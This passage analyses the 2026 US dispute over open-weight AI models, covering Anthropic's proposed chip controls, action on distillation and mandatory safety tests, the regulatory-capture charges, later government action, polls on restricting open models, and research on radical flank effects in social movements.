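Almost all of the 77 names on the IT-Online list are companies or investors. The list includes no university, civil-liberties group or free-market think tank, and EleutherAI is also absent. The letter shows that a large part of the technology industry would fight a ban on open weights. It is much weaker evidence about academics, civil-liberties lawyers and libertarians, the allies a safety bill is most likely to win.

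### Anthropic's three measures

In a reply Anthropic published on 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He opposed stopping American businesses from using Chinese models because he thought it would do nothing about the two dangers that worry him most.

His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has, then use it to gain lasting military superiority or to repress its own people. This danger exists whether or not anyone publishes the weights. The most dangerous model might be one that a company trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army.

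His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will have serious alignment problems. He accepts that open models may be riskier in these ways. But legitimate American businesses are unlikely to carry out such attacks, so a rule for those businesses wouldn't stop the attackers. It would protect Anthropic from competition, which he says has never been his goal.

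He proposes three other measures. The first is to stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to act against smuggling. China can make only a limited number of chips, so he thinks it would need American chips to train more powerful models than the United States does.

The second is a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which needs far less computing power than training from scratch and so lets Chinese companies partly evade the chip controls. Amodei thinks distillation can bring them within a few months of the American frontier but not past it. This view also lets him reconcile his faith in chip controls with the arrival of a model as good as K3.

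The third is mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. The industry proposals he praises would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. He admits that testing would have to be global to work, and so include China. He thinks China might take part, since AI-designed biological weapons would threaten it too.

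Amodei agreed with much of the industry letter but didn't accept that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. In biology, he fears open weights could favour attackers, because a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a defence would take years. He wants tests to settle such questions instead of either side assuming the answer.

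### Do the measures amount to a ban?

Masnick's main charge is that Anthropic opposes a ban only in name. He compares distillation to reading, not theft, and points out that the American companies trained their own models on whatever text they could find. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* makes the same complaint, citing Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of a copyright lawsuit over pirated books. Masnick also argues that restricting open models would ensure that developers build the wider open ecosystem on foreign tools.

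The measures come closer to a ban for some developers than for others. They would hardly affect a university that publishes a small model. An American company with an open frontier model would mainly face the tests, whereas Moonshot would also have fewer chips to train on and less access to American models to learn from. Since the best open models are Chinese, the three measures together could leave Americans with much weaker open models, even though downloading open models would remain legal.

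The tests could have an even larger effect. Scott Alexander argues that open models may soon fail them, and the evidence since July supports him. In a joint report with the House Select Committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says an unnamed American frontier developer found in September that Z.ai's newest open model, apparently GLM-5.3, could build complete exploits (working attacks on software flaws) at a level comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. The committee adds that anyone can strip the open model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

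The unnamed developer may sell closed models and so have a reason to stress the danger. Even so, if a regulator had set the limit at Mythos Preview's hacking ability, the best open model might have exceeded it within about two months of Amodei's post. In July, Mowshowitz expected open models to reach that level within a year.

The committee concludes that nobody can still assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in cybersecurity. Its own example is less dramatic, because the model caught up after five months, roughly in line with earlier estimates. But this time, the closed model it caught up with was itself dangerous.

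Amodei leaves open the possibility that developers will find ways to make open models safe enough to pass, and cites research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in modules. But he doesn't say what result would count as a pass. Open developers can't tell from his post whether he is proposing a standard that open models could meet or an effective ban, so some of the suspicion is reasonable. Anthropic could reduce it by publishing a proposed threshold and saying which existing open models would meet it.

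### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an investor who has advised the Trump White House on AI, accuses Amodei of using fear to get rules that only Anthropic can easily follow. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the argument resumed in mid-August. Sacks predicted that models would wait for approval in long queues like those at the DMV, the American office that issues driving licences, while China moved ahead without the same constraints. He said that Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, while Sacks's side thinks it is too powerful to centralise.

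Amodei answered that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and help smaller competitors. Many of the laws it has backed exempt companies below a certain revenue or training cost. He said he wanted rules that left room for open models while dealing with their specific risks. He also argued that open models only partly prevent a concentration of power, because training and running them still takes a lot of computing power.

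The exemptions address the concern about startups well, but they wouldn't help Meta or Nvidia, large companies that publish models. A developer that gives its model away also can't recover the cost of testing from sales of that model. Chip controls and action on distillation would hurt Anthropic's cheapest competitors and do little harm to Anthropic. Mandatory tests fit the accusation less well, because they could delay Anthropic's own releases too.

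The New York Times report on private lobbying named Anthropic as well as OpenAI. The report doesn't prove that Amodei's denial was false, because "restricting" Chinese models could mean the chip and distillation measures he openly supports. But it helps explain why critics doubted the denial.

### A second letter, about speed

On 28 July, a day after Amodei's reply, AI company employees published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". Axios reported more than 1,100 signatories from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies. Willison counted 1,324 by 2 August, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

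They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to Willison, they were worried about competitive pressure and about AI systems speeding up AI research. The core request he quotes doesn't mention open weights.

OpenAI, Google and Meta signed the first letter, and employees of all three, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the second. Altman called the employees' petition very important and said OpenAI had helped draft it. Many people in the industry evidently see no conflict between defending open models and wanting a way to slow frontier development, although a slowdown would eventually need some rule for open models too.

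The petition probably wouldn't win over libertarians who reject nearly all advance regulation. Shortly before it came out, an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" wrote that he would press a button for a coordinated global slowdown. Adam Thierer, the R Street scholar who wanted a moratorium on state AI laws, replied that anyone at a leading laboratory who fantasises about a pause is a hypocrite unless they leave. Thierer objected to slowing AI down, so keeping quiet about open weights wouldn't have answered him.

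### What Washington did next

The US government didn't ban Chinese open models. In late July the New York Times reported that the White House preferred bans on specific models to a general ban. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the executive branch had neither issued a broad policy on distillation nor blacklisted any company over it.

The US government limited its own use of Chinese models. On 24 July, the day of the industry letter, the Department of Homeland Security signed an order telling civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and outside services built on its models. The order became public only on 19 October, according to Freedom Bunker's *DeepSeek Is Now Designing Huawei’s AI Chips* (2026), and private companies could keep using DeepSeek.

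Congress considered going further. The China FIREWALL Act, which a Democrat and a Republican introduced on 1 October, would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's draft defence bill would bar the Pentagon from using the models of ten Chinese companies and any models derived from them, including those made by distillation. Anysphere, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model on one of Moonshot's, so the Pentagon might have to stop using it.

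Other legislators wanted more American open models. On 1 September Congress advanced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which would promote them and publicise the risks of open models from foreign adversaries. A Global Times article, *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, accused Congress of double standards.

The measure closest to Anthropic's wishes was a chip rule that the Commerce Department issued on 16 November. It concerns Chinese companies that rent American computing power in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence if they know a data centre will give such a company more than 12 million units of processing performance, equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

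Legislators from both parties then tried to add stricter chip controls to the defence bill, with support from the Republican speaker and the Democratic leader in the House. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the momentum to a scandal over Jensen Huang's ties to a former executive of a company suspected of diverting chips to China, so Anthropic's arguments may have had little to do with the push for stricter controls.

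Anthropic also acted against distillation. Zhou reports that it limited how users could extract its models' reasoning, banned tens of thousands of accounts, and claimed to have cut the amount of reasoning people could copy by 90% to 99%. Sacks, Anthropic's best-known critic, came close to agreeing with the company on this point when he suggested that such defences could make government action on open models less urgent.

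On 20 November the two House committees published the results of their seven-month investigation. Their Republican chairmen wanted Chinese models out of federal systems and the sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. They didn't propose a general ban, even though their report describes the kind of attack that Alexander expects to lead to one. In late September and early October, hackers broke into several of South Korea's largest banks, reportedly with a Chinese tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. This is only a weak test of Alexander's prediction, because the attack happened in another country and may not have been damaging enough to frighten Americans.

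The most direct threat to Chinese open releases came from Beijing. On 16 October China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on advanced AI models and required companies to register such exports immediately, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the draft's alternative thresholds include 10²⁶ training operations, two trillion parameters, and a place in the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would exceed the second. Access through websites and paid services would stay exempt, so the rules could treat publishing weights more strictly than selling access. Sacks had warned that China wouldn't constrain its own companies as Amodei wanted to constrain American ones. The draft has a different purpose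 from safety testing, but it weakens Sacks's assumption that Chinese companies will always be free to release what they like.

### The cost to safety advocates

This episode doesn't directly show how much support AI safety legislation would lose by opposing all open-weight frontier models, because no safety bill under consideration made that demand. It does show how quickly the industry can organize against a restriction. The industry letter grew from 25 signatories to 235 in nine days, in response to reports of a policy the government hadn't adopted. A bill against all open frontier releases would face opposition from the same companies, which now have a shared letter and a mailing list.

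Safety advocates and Anthropic took some of the blame anyway. Anton Leicht, whom Mowshowitz quotes, called the letter pushback against "an agenda that mostly doesn't exist". Mowshowitz complains that critics imagined "doomers" had taken over the White House. Mowshowitz is hardly neutral, but Sacks's accusations show that at least one opponent treated Anthropic as the main enemy of open models, even though the threats of sanctions came from the Treasury.

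Anthropic could have avoided some of the criticism by signing. Google and OpenAI also sell closed models, and they escaped most of it after signing. Amodei refused to endorse safety claims he thought were false. That was more honest, but it left the company on what Axios called a lonely island, although customers kept paying its high prices.

Any damage from the July dispute to safety legislation is hard to find. The FRONTIER Act appeared the day before the industry letter. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Representative Sam Liccardo said in September that both large developers and safety advocates supported disclosure, transparency and outside audits. After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act to add reporting and audit duties, perhaps without her Republican co-author. The reported changes don't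 concern open weights. More than two dozen House members from both parties also formed an AI safety caucus. But the elections and the Hugging Face attack could easily have hidden any support lost because of the dispute.

Hostility to Chinese models probably won't bring new allies to people who oppose open releases. According to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), the investigators also examined whether American policy left companies to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones. Their first group of recommendations is about building an American alternative. These politicians might support chip controls, and perhaps tests, but they want American companies to publish strong open models. A bill that banned all open frontier releases would therefore lose their support too.

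## Public support: polls and research on hard-line movements

The companies that signed the July 2026 industry letter would fight a ban on open-weight frontier models. But legislators also depend on voters, and people who favour an uncompromising position think the public agrees with them. American pollsters have asked about AI regulation many times since 2023 but rarely about open weights, and the answers depend heavily on the wording.

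### The few polls about open models

The most direct evidence, now three years old, is *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models* from the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that argues for more caution about AI. In July 2024, AIPI asked people to weigh security against free speech in AI models, as Robertson (2024) reported in *What voters want on AI from Trump*, a Politico newsletter. That September, it wrote a poll on SB 1047 with Dean Ball, who was sceptical of regulating AI, and published the results as *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

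| Poll | Sample | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI and YouGov, 2–6 September 2023 | 1,118 American voters | Support or oppose open-sourcing powerful AI models | 23% support, 47% oppose |
| AIPI, July 2024 | Nearly 1,000 people | More secure models that protect against Chinese competition, or less secure ones that might protect free speech | The secure models led by 43 points |
| AIPI and Ball, 13–14 September 2024 | 1,018 likely California voters | Worry more about bad actors using AI, or about the power of Big Tech and closed models | 54% bad actors, 31% concentrated power |

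The 2023 result is too lopsided to be explained by sampling error, which was about 3 points. But around 30% took neither side, and AIPI admits that it simplified the question because most people wouldn't know what model weights are. Its announcement paraphrases the question instead of quoting it. Some respondents may have been thinking of source code, or of anything free on the internet. They also answered long before cheap Chinese models became common in American products.

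The 2024 question about free speech is less useful because it combined openness with weak security and competition with China. Someone with no opinion about open models could easily have chosen the secure option. The same poll found that only 31% of Trump voters agreed with J.D. Vance that open source could remedy political bias in AI. Conservative arguments for openness may therefore matter more to think tanks and investors than to Republican voters.

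Ball's involvement makes the third poll the fairest of the three, but it measured people's worries rather than their support for a rule. More people worried mainly about concentrated power (31%) than opposed SB 1047 (25%), so at least some people with that worry didn't oppose the bill, which covered open models.

In a June 2024 AIPI poll reported by TIME, 63% of voters wanted to make it illegal to export powerful models to adversaries such as China, and 14% disagreed. Taken literally, such a law would stop open releases of those models, because people in China can download the weights. But most respondents were probably thinking of sales, so the poll is only indirect evidence of their views on open weights.

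Experts disagree about how to regulate open models. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites a poll in which AI experts split over banning future open-source models "that can be used to create weapons of mass destruction". Such a ban would apply only above a capability threshold, so blanket opposition presumably has even less support among experts. *AI Model Registries* (2024) likewise found no consensus, among experts or the public, on whether open models should face heavier or lighter regulation than closed ones.

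Nobody seems to have published a good poll on blanket opposition, which would mean asking people whether the government should forbid the release of a frontier model's weights even when tests find the model safe. The 2023 poll suggests that the public would lean towards restriction if asked, but it relied on an advocacy group's simplified question, so a sponsor can't use it to predict how voters would react to a real bill in 2026.

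### A 52-point swing on the same bill

Organisations on both sides of SB 1047 polled it within about two months, and their surveys show how much wording matters. Economic Security Project Action, one of the bill's sponsors, published *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024). AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) mentioned the worry that such laws would hit small and open-source developers hardest. The California Chamber of Commerce commissioned the survey at the other extreme, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024).

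| Sponsor | Whom it asked | What respondents read about the bill | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic Security Project Action | 1,136 voters nationwide | Whether they wanted the governor to sign it | 80% | Not in the announcement |
| AIPI and Ball | 1,018 likely California voters | Audits, penalties and a new state board; possible harm to open-source AI; possible cyberattacks and bioweapons | 62% | 25% |
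| AIPI alone | California voters | Safety tests and liability; possible harm to small and open-source developers | 59% | 20% |
| California Chamber of Commerce | 1,005 likely California voters | Fines of tens of millions of dollars for small startups; companies and jobs leaving the state | 28% | 46% |

The Chamber's pollster never told respondents what SB 1047 was meant to prevent. A Chamber spokeswoman told The American Prospect that the question came directly from language in the bill. But the bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so few small startups had reason to fear it.

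The poll that AIPI wrote with Ball is the best guide to opinion on SB 1047. It found that 62% of voters supported the bill even after reading that it might concentrate power in the industry by harming open-source AI, an objection that influenced Mozilla and members of Congress. But the bill applied the same tests to open and closed models, so the poll doesn't show whether voters would support a ban on open-weight models.

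AIPI also polled Californians on the amendments that Anthropic wanted. In *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic’s Proposed Changes*, it reported 65% support for the bill as written and 25% opposition. People who oppose compromise could cite this result, but few respondents are likely to have known enough about the bill to judge whether removing a state agency would weaken it.

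### Would voters choose a ban?

Polls about pausing AI vary in a similar way. In April 2023 YouGov (2023) told 20,810 American adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a six-month pause on some AI development, and 69% supported a pause while 13% opposed it. AI Impacts, a research group, compared several polls from that period and found that support ranged from 49% for a legally enforced pause to 80% in one YouGov version. When the research organisation Rethink Priorities gave people arguments from both sides, 51% supported a pause and 25% opposed it.

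More recently, PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* reported that a clear majority would like a law against superintelligence. When YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults in September 2026 for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), very few wanted to stop AI completely. Most wanted it to slow down, and most also thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. People can consistently want AI without wanting superintelligence, so a campaign that calls simply for "stopping AI" would lose many of them.

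AIPI came closest to testing whether an uncompromising demand wins when it surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. According to its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), respondents compared three policies, two at a time: no regulation of AI developers, mandatory guardrails against extreme risks such as bioweapons, and a temporary ban on building anything more powerful than existing systems until research proved it safe.

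| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Guardrails or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |

Voters preferred a ban to doing nothing, but they preferred guardrails to a ban by about three to one. This held for both Democrats and Republicans. An advocate who shows a legislator only the comparison with doing nothing can present the ban as popular, but an opponent can then take away most of that support by offering guardrails.

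The same thing happened to a proposed ban on local data centres. It had 57% support when the alternative was a data centre with no AI rules, and 38% when the alternative came with guardrails.

The full questionnaire, *AI Toplines* (2026), shows an even sharper contrast. When AIPI asked whether companies should refrain from building AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control, 82% agreed. Only 21% chose a ban over guardrails, though the two proposals are similar. People tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements that mention no drawbacks. Respondents had also just answered a series of questions about cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks, which may have made any restriction more attractive.

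In the same questionnaire, 86% of respondents agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", the most popular proposal in the survey. Taken literally, this would rule out open-weight frontier releases, because developers can't shut down downloaded copies. But AIPI didn't specify how the switch would work, and few respondents can have been thinking about downloaded weights, so an advocate who quoted the 86% as support for a ban would be misleading legislators.

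Comparisons with China also have some effect on public opinion. America's New Majority Project found that support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points after people considered the threat of China leading the world in AI, but only to 33%. In Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), most voters chose stricter rules even if China might take the lead.

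Public opinion may not do much to stop legislators from weakening AI safety bills. AIPI found 65% support for compulsory government review of advanced models and 22% for voluntary review. It later announced *Three in Four Voters Support the White House Accord on Super Intelligence*, although that accord is voluntary and unenforceable. Voters seem to approve of most things that sound like AI safety, so a legislator who replaces a strict duty with a weak one can still tell them that she acted.

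### Why a popular bill can still fail

Salience is how much an issue matters to people when they vote. A legislator gains little from pleasing a large majority if they forget the bill by election day, and she can lose her seat by angering a minority who remember it.

In AIPI's 2023 poll on open source, 47% of voters opposed open-sourcing powerful models and 23% supported it. In a district of 100,000 voters with the same split, a legislator who backs restrictions would gain 470 votes if one in 100 opponents of open-sourcing changed their vote over the issue, but lose 1,150 if one in 20 supporters did. The gains and losses would cancel out if supporters were just over twice as likely as opponents to change their vote.

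Some supporters of open-weight models care strongly about a ban because it would take away something they use. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) studied a Reddit forum for people who run open models themselves. Some members regarded regulation such as SB 1047's "kill switch" as incompatible with open distribution. Others approved of publishing weights partly because it would make later laws pointless. In a survey by the startup investor Y Combinator, cited in the Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea*, nearly half of the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products. Y Combinator opposes a ban and surveyed its own network, so the figure doesn't measure public opinion, but it does show that many founders have a reason to contact their representatives.

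Such people are probably too few to decide many elections, but they can testify that a clause won't work, sign letters or fund a campaign. Favourable polls didn't save SB 1047 from a veto, and they probably wouldn't save a ban on open releases either.

AI has become a more prominent political issue since 2024, when AIPI conceded that it was less salient than other topics. In May 2026, Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* reported that 77% of registered voters called regulation extremely or very urgent. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 65% said the government had done too little. Neither organisation campaigns for AI safety laws, so these results are good evidence that the concern is real, although it is easy for people to call an issue urgent when an interviewer has just raised it.

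A better test is whether AI would change how people vote. Data for Progress and Guardrails Action, which supports strong regulation, surveyed more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio before the 2026 elections. According to Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026), about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate funded by AI companies' super PACs. People are bad at predicting their own votes, and the sponsors wanted to discourage candidates from taking that money, but even a much smaller effect would matter in a close race.

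Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* cites a May 2025 survey in which more than 70% of likely voters wanted state and federal regulators involved in AI policy. President Trump nevertheless sided with the industry against state regulation. If AI becomes a major voting issue, the reasons will probably be jobs and distrust of the companies. Legislators could respond to both concerns without restricting open-weight models.

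PauseAI hopes to overcome low salience by organising the voters who already agree. But in the polls, many more people would accept guardrails than a ban, so an organisation that insists on a ban has fewer potential recruits. The polls do not measure whether those recruits would be more committed.

### What experiments say about hard-line wings

An unpopular demand might still help a movement by making its other demands look moderate. Sociologists use the term "radical flank effect" for how a movement's hard-line wing affects support for its moderates. The effect is positive if the moderates benefit from the comparison and negative if people blame them for what the radicals do.

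*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), by Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg, reports two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group and a second group in the same movement. The researchers kept the description of the moderate group the same and varied the second group's tactics and agenda separately.

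When the second group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, participants saw the moderate group as less radical, identified with it more and supported it more. A radical agenda didn't have this effect. This weakens the case for citing the study in defence of blanket opposition to open weights, which is a radical demand that involves no radical tactics.

*The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), an earlier paper by Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, tested how radical tactics affect support for the groups that use them. In six experiments, participants read about protests for causes that included animal rights and opposition to abortion. They supported a movement less when its members took actions such as blocking a highway or vandalising property. In five of the six experiments, they also supported the underlying cause less. The effect was mostly independent of participants' politics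 and their prior views on the issue.

The two papers are compatible, because extreme protesters can make themselves unpopular while making a more moderate group look better. It is harder to tell whether this helps the law both groups want, since the moderate group's popularity is of little use if people have turned against its cause.

Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed the same 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway around London for several days in November 2022. Their paper, *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024), reports that support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth.

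The 2.6-point rise in support for Friends of the Earth is small, and something else that week could have contributed, because the study had no comparison group of people who had missed the news. The researchers didn't find a matching rise in support for climate policy, so legislators had no obvious new reason to vote for a climate bill.

This research is mainly about tactics, and the protesters who gathered outside Meta's office in 2023 made a hard-line demand in an ordinary, peaceful way. Feinberg and colleagues' results therefore don't show that such a protest harms the safety movement, and Simpson and colleagues' results suggest that it probably doesn't help moderates much either.

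A hard demand could still help through bargaining. In 1975 the psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked students to work unpaid with young offenders for two hours a week over two years. After the students refused, the researchers asked them to take a group to the zoo once, and half agreed. Among students who were asked only about the zoo trip, 17% agreed.

In a second experiment, making a large request first helped only if the same person made both requests. About 56% then agreed to the smaller one. If a different person made it, about 11% agreed, compared with 32% of those who heard only the smaller request. Cialdini concluded that people were returning a concession, and a new person hadn't made one. Each group had only about 20 students, and legislators may not respond to political demands as students did to a request about a zoo trip. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that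 PauseAI's demands would make a different organisation's bill easier to pass.

### Does a frightening message backfire?

The replies Soares got from prospective endorsers suggested that plain talk about extinction needn't repel serious people, but he didn't choose those endorsers at random. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran a more rigorous test in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments, they showed 10,800 people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits.

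Headlines about AI catastrophe made people more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias. So an advocate can talk about extinction without drawing attention away from the issues that unions or civil-liberties groups care about. But people remained much more worried about the immediate harms, which suggests that an organisation working only on extinction will struggle to match the appeal of one that also talks about jobs.

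Hoes and Gilardi measured worry, not support for a law, and they didn't vary whether the messenger also wanted to ban open-weight models. Their results support Soares's advice to speak plainly, but they don't show what advocates should demand.

### Can some groups demand while others negotiate?

PauseAI proposes a division of labour in which it mobilises the public while other organisations advise politicians. For open weights, this would mean one group opposing every frontier release while another negotiates a bill with common tests. The negotiators could then present their bill to Mozilla as the reasonable alternative.

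The civil rights movement is the usual precedent. The sociologist Herbert Haines examined donations to civil rights organisations between 1957 and 1970 and found that outside funding for moderate groups rose as more radical ones became prominent. He argued that some donors supported the moderates because the radicals alarmed them. But riots and a changing political climate also alarmed donors, so it is hard to say how much the radicals' demands contributed.

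Moderates are most likely to benefit from hard-liners when the audience can easily tell the two apart. Simpson and colleagues made that easy by describing two separate groups to people who mostly had nothing at stake. AI safety organisations are harder to tell apart because they share donors, staff and research. The public may not notice these connections, but a suspicious open-source developer will look for them.

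The audience also has to believe that the moderates won't demand more later. A louder campaign for a ban would make a mild bill more alarming to someone who, like the critic of the FRONTIER Act, fears that a regulator will later tighten the bill's thresholds, because the campaign would show that some of the bill's supporters want a ban next.

In July 2026, critics blamed Anthropic for a ban that it said it opposed. A small safety organisation would find that kind of association even harder to escape. The public might be more forgiving. In AIPI's 2023 poll, 68% thought companies that called for strict safety controls were trying to do what was best for the public, while 31% suspected self-interest. Distrust of the industry's political spending in 2026 suggests that fewer people would trust those companies' motives now.

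Negotiators can reduce the damage by publicly opposing a ban, though this loses them some goodwill among hard-liners. They can also write the limit into the bill, as SB 53 does by leaving its thresholds to the legislature, so that a developer who distrusts the safety movement doesn't have to rely on a regulator's promise.
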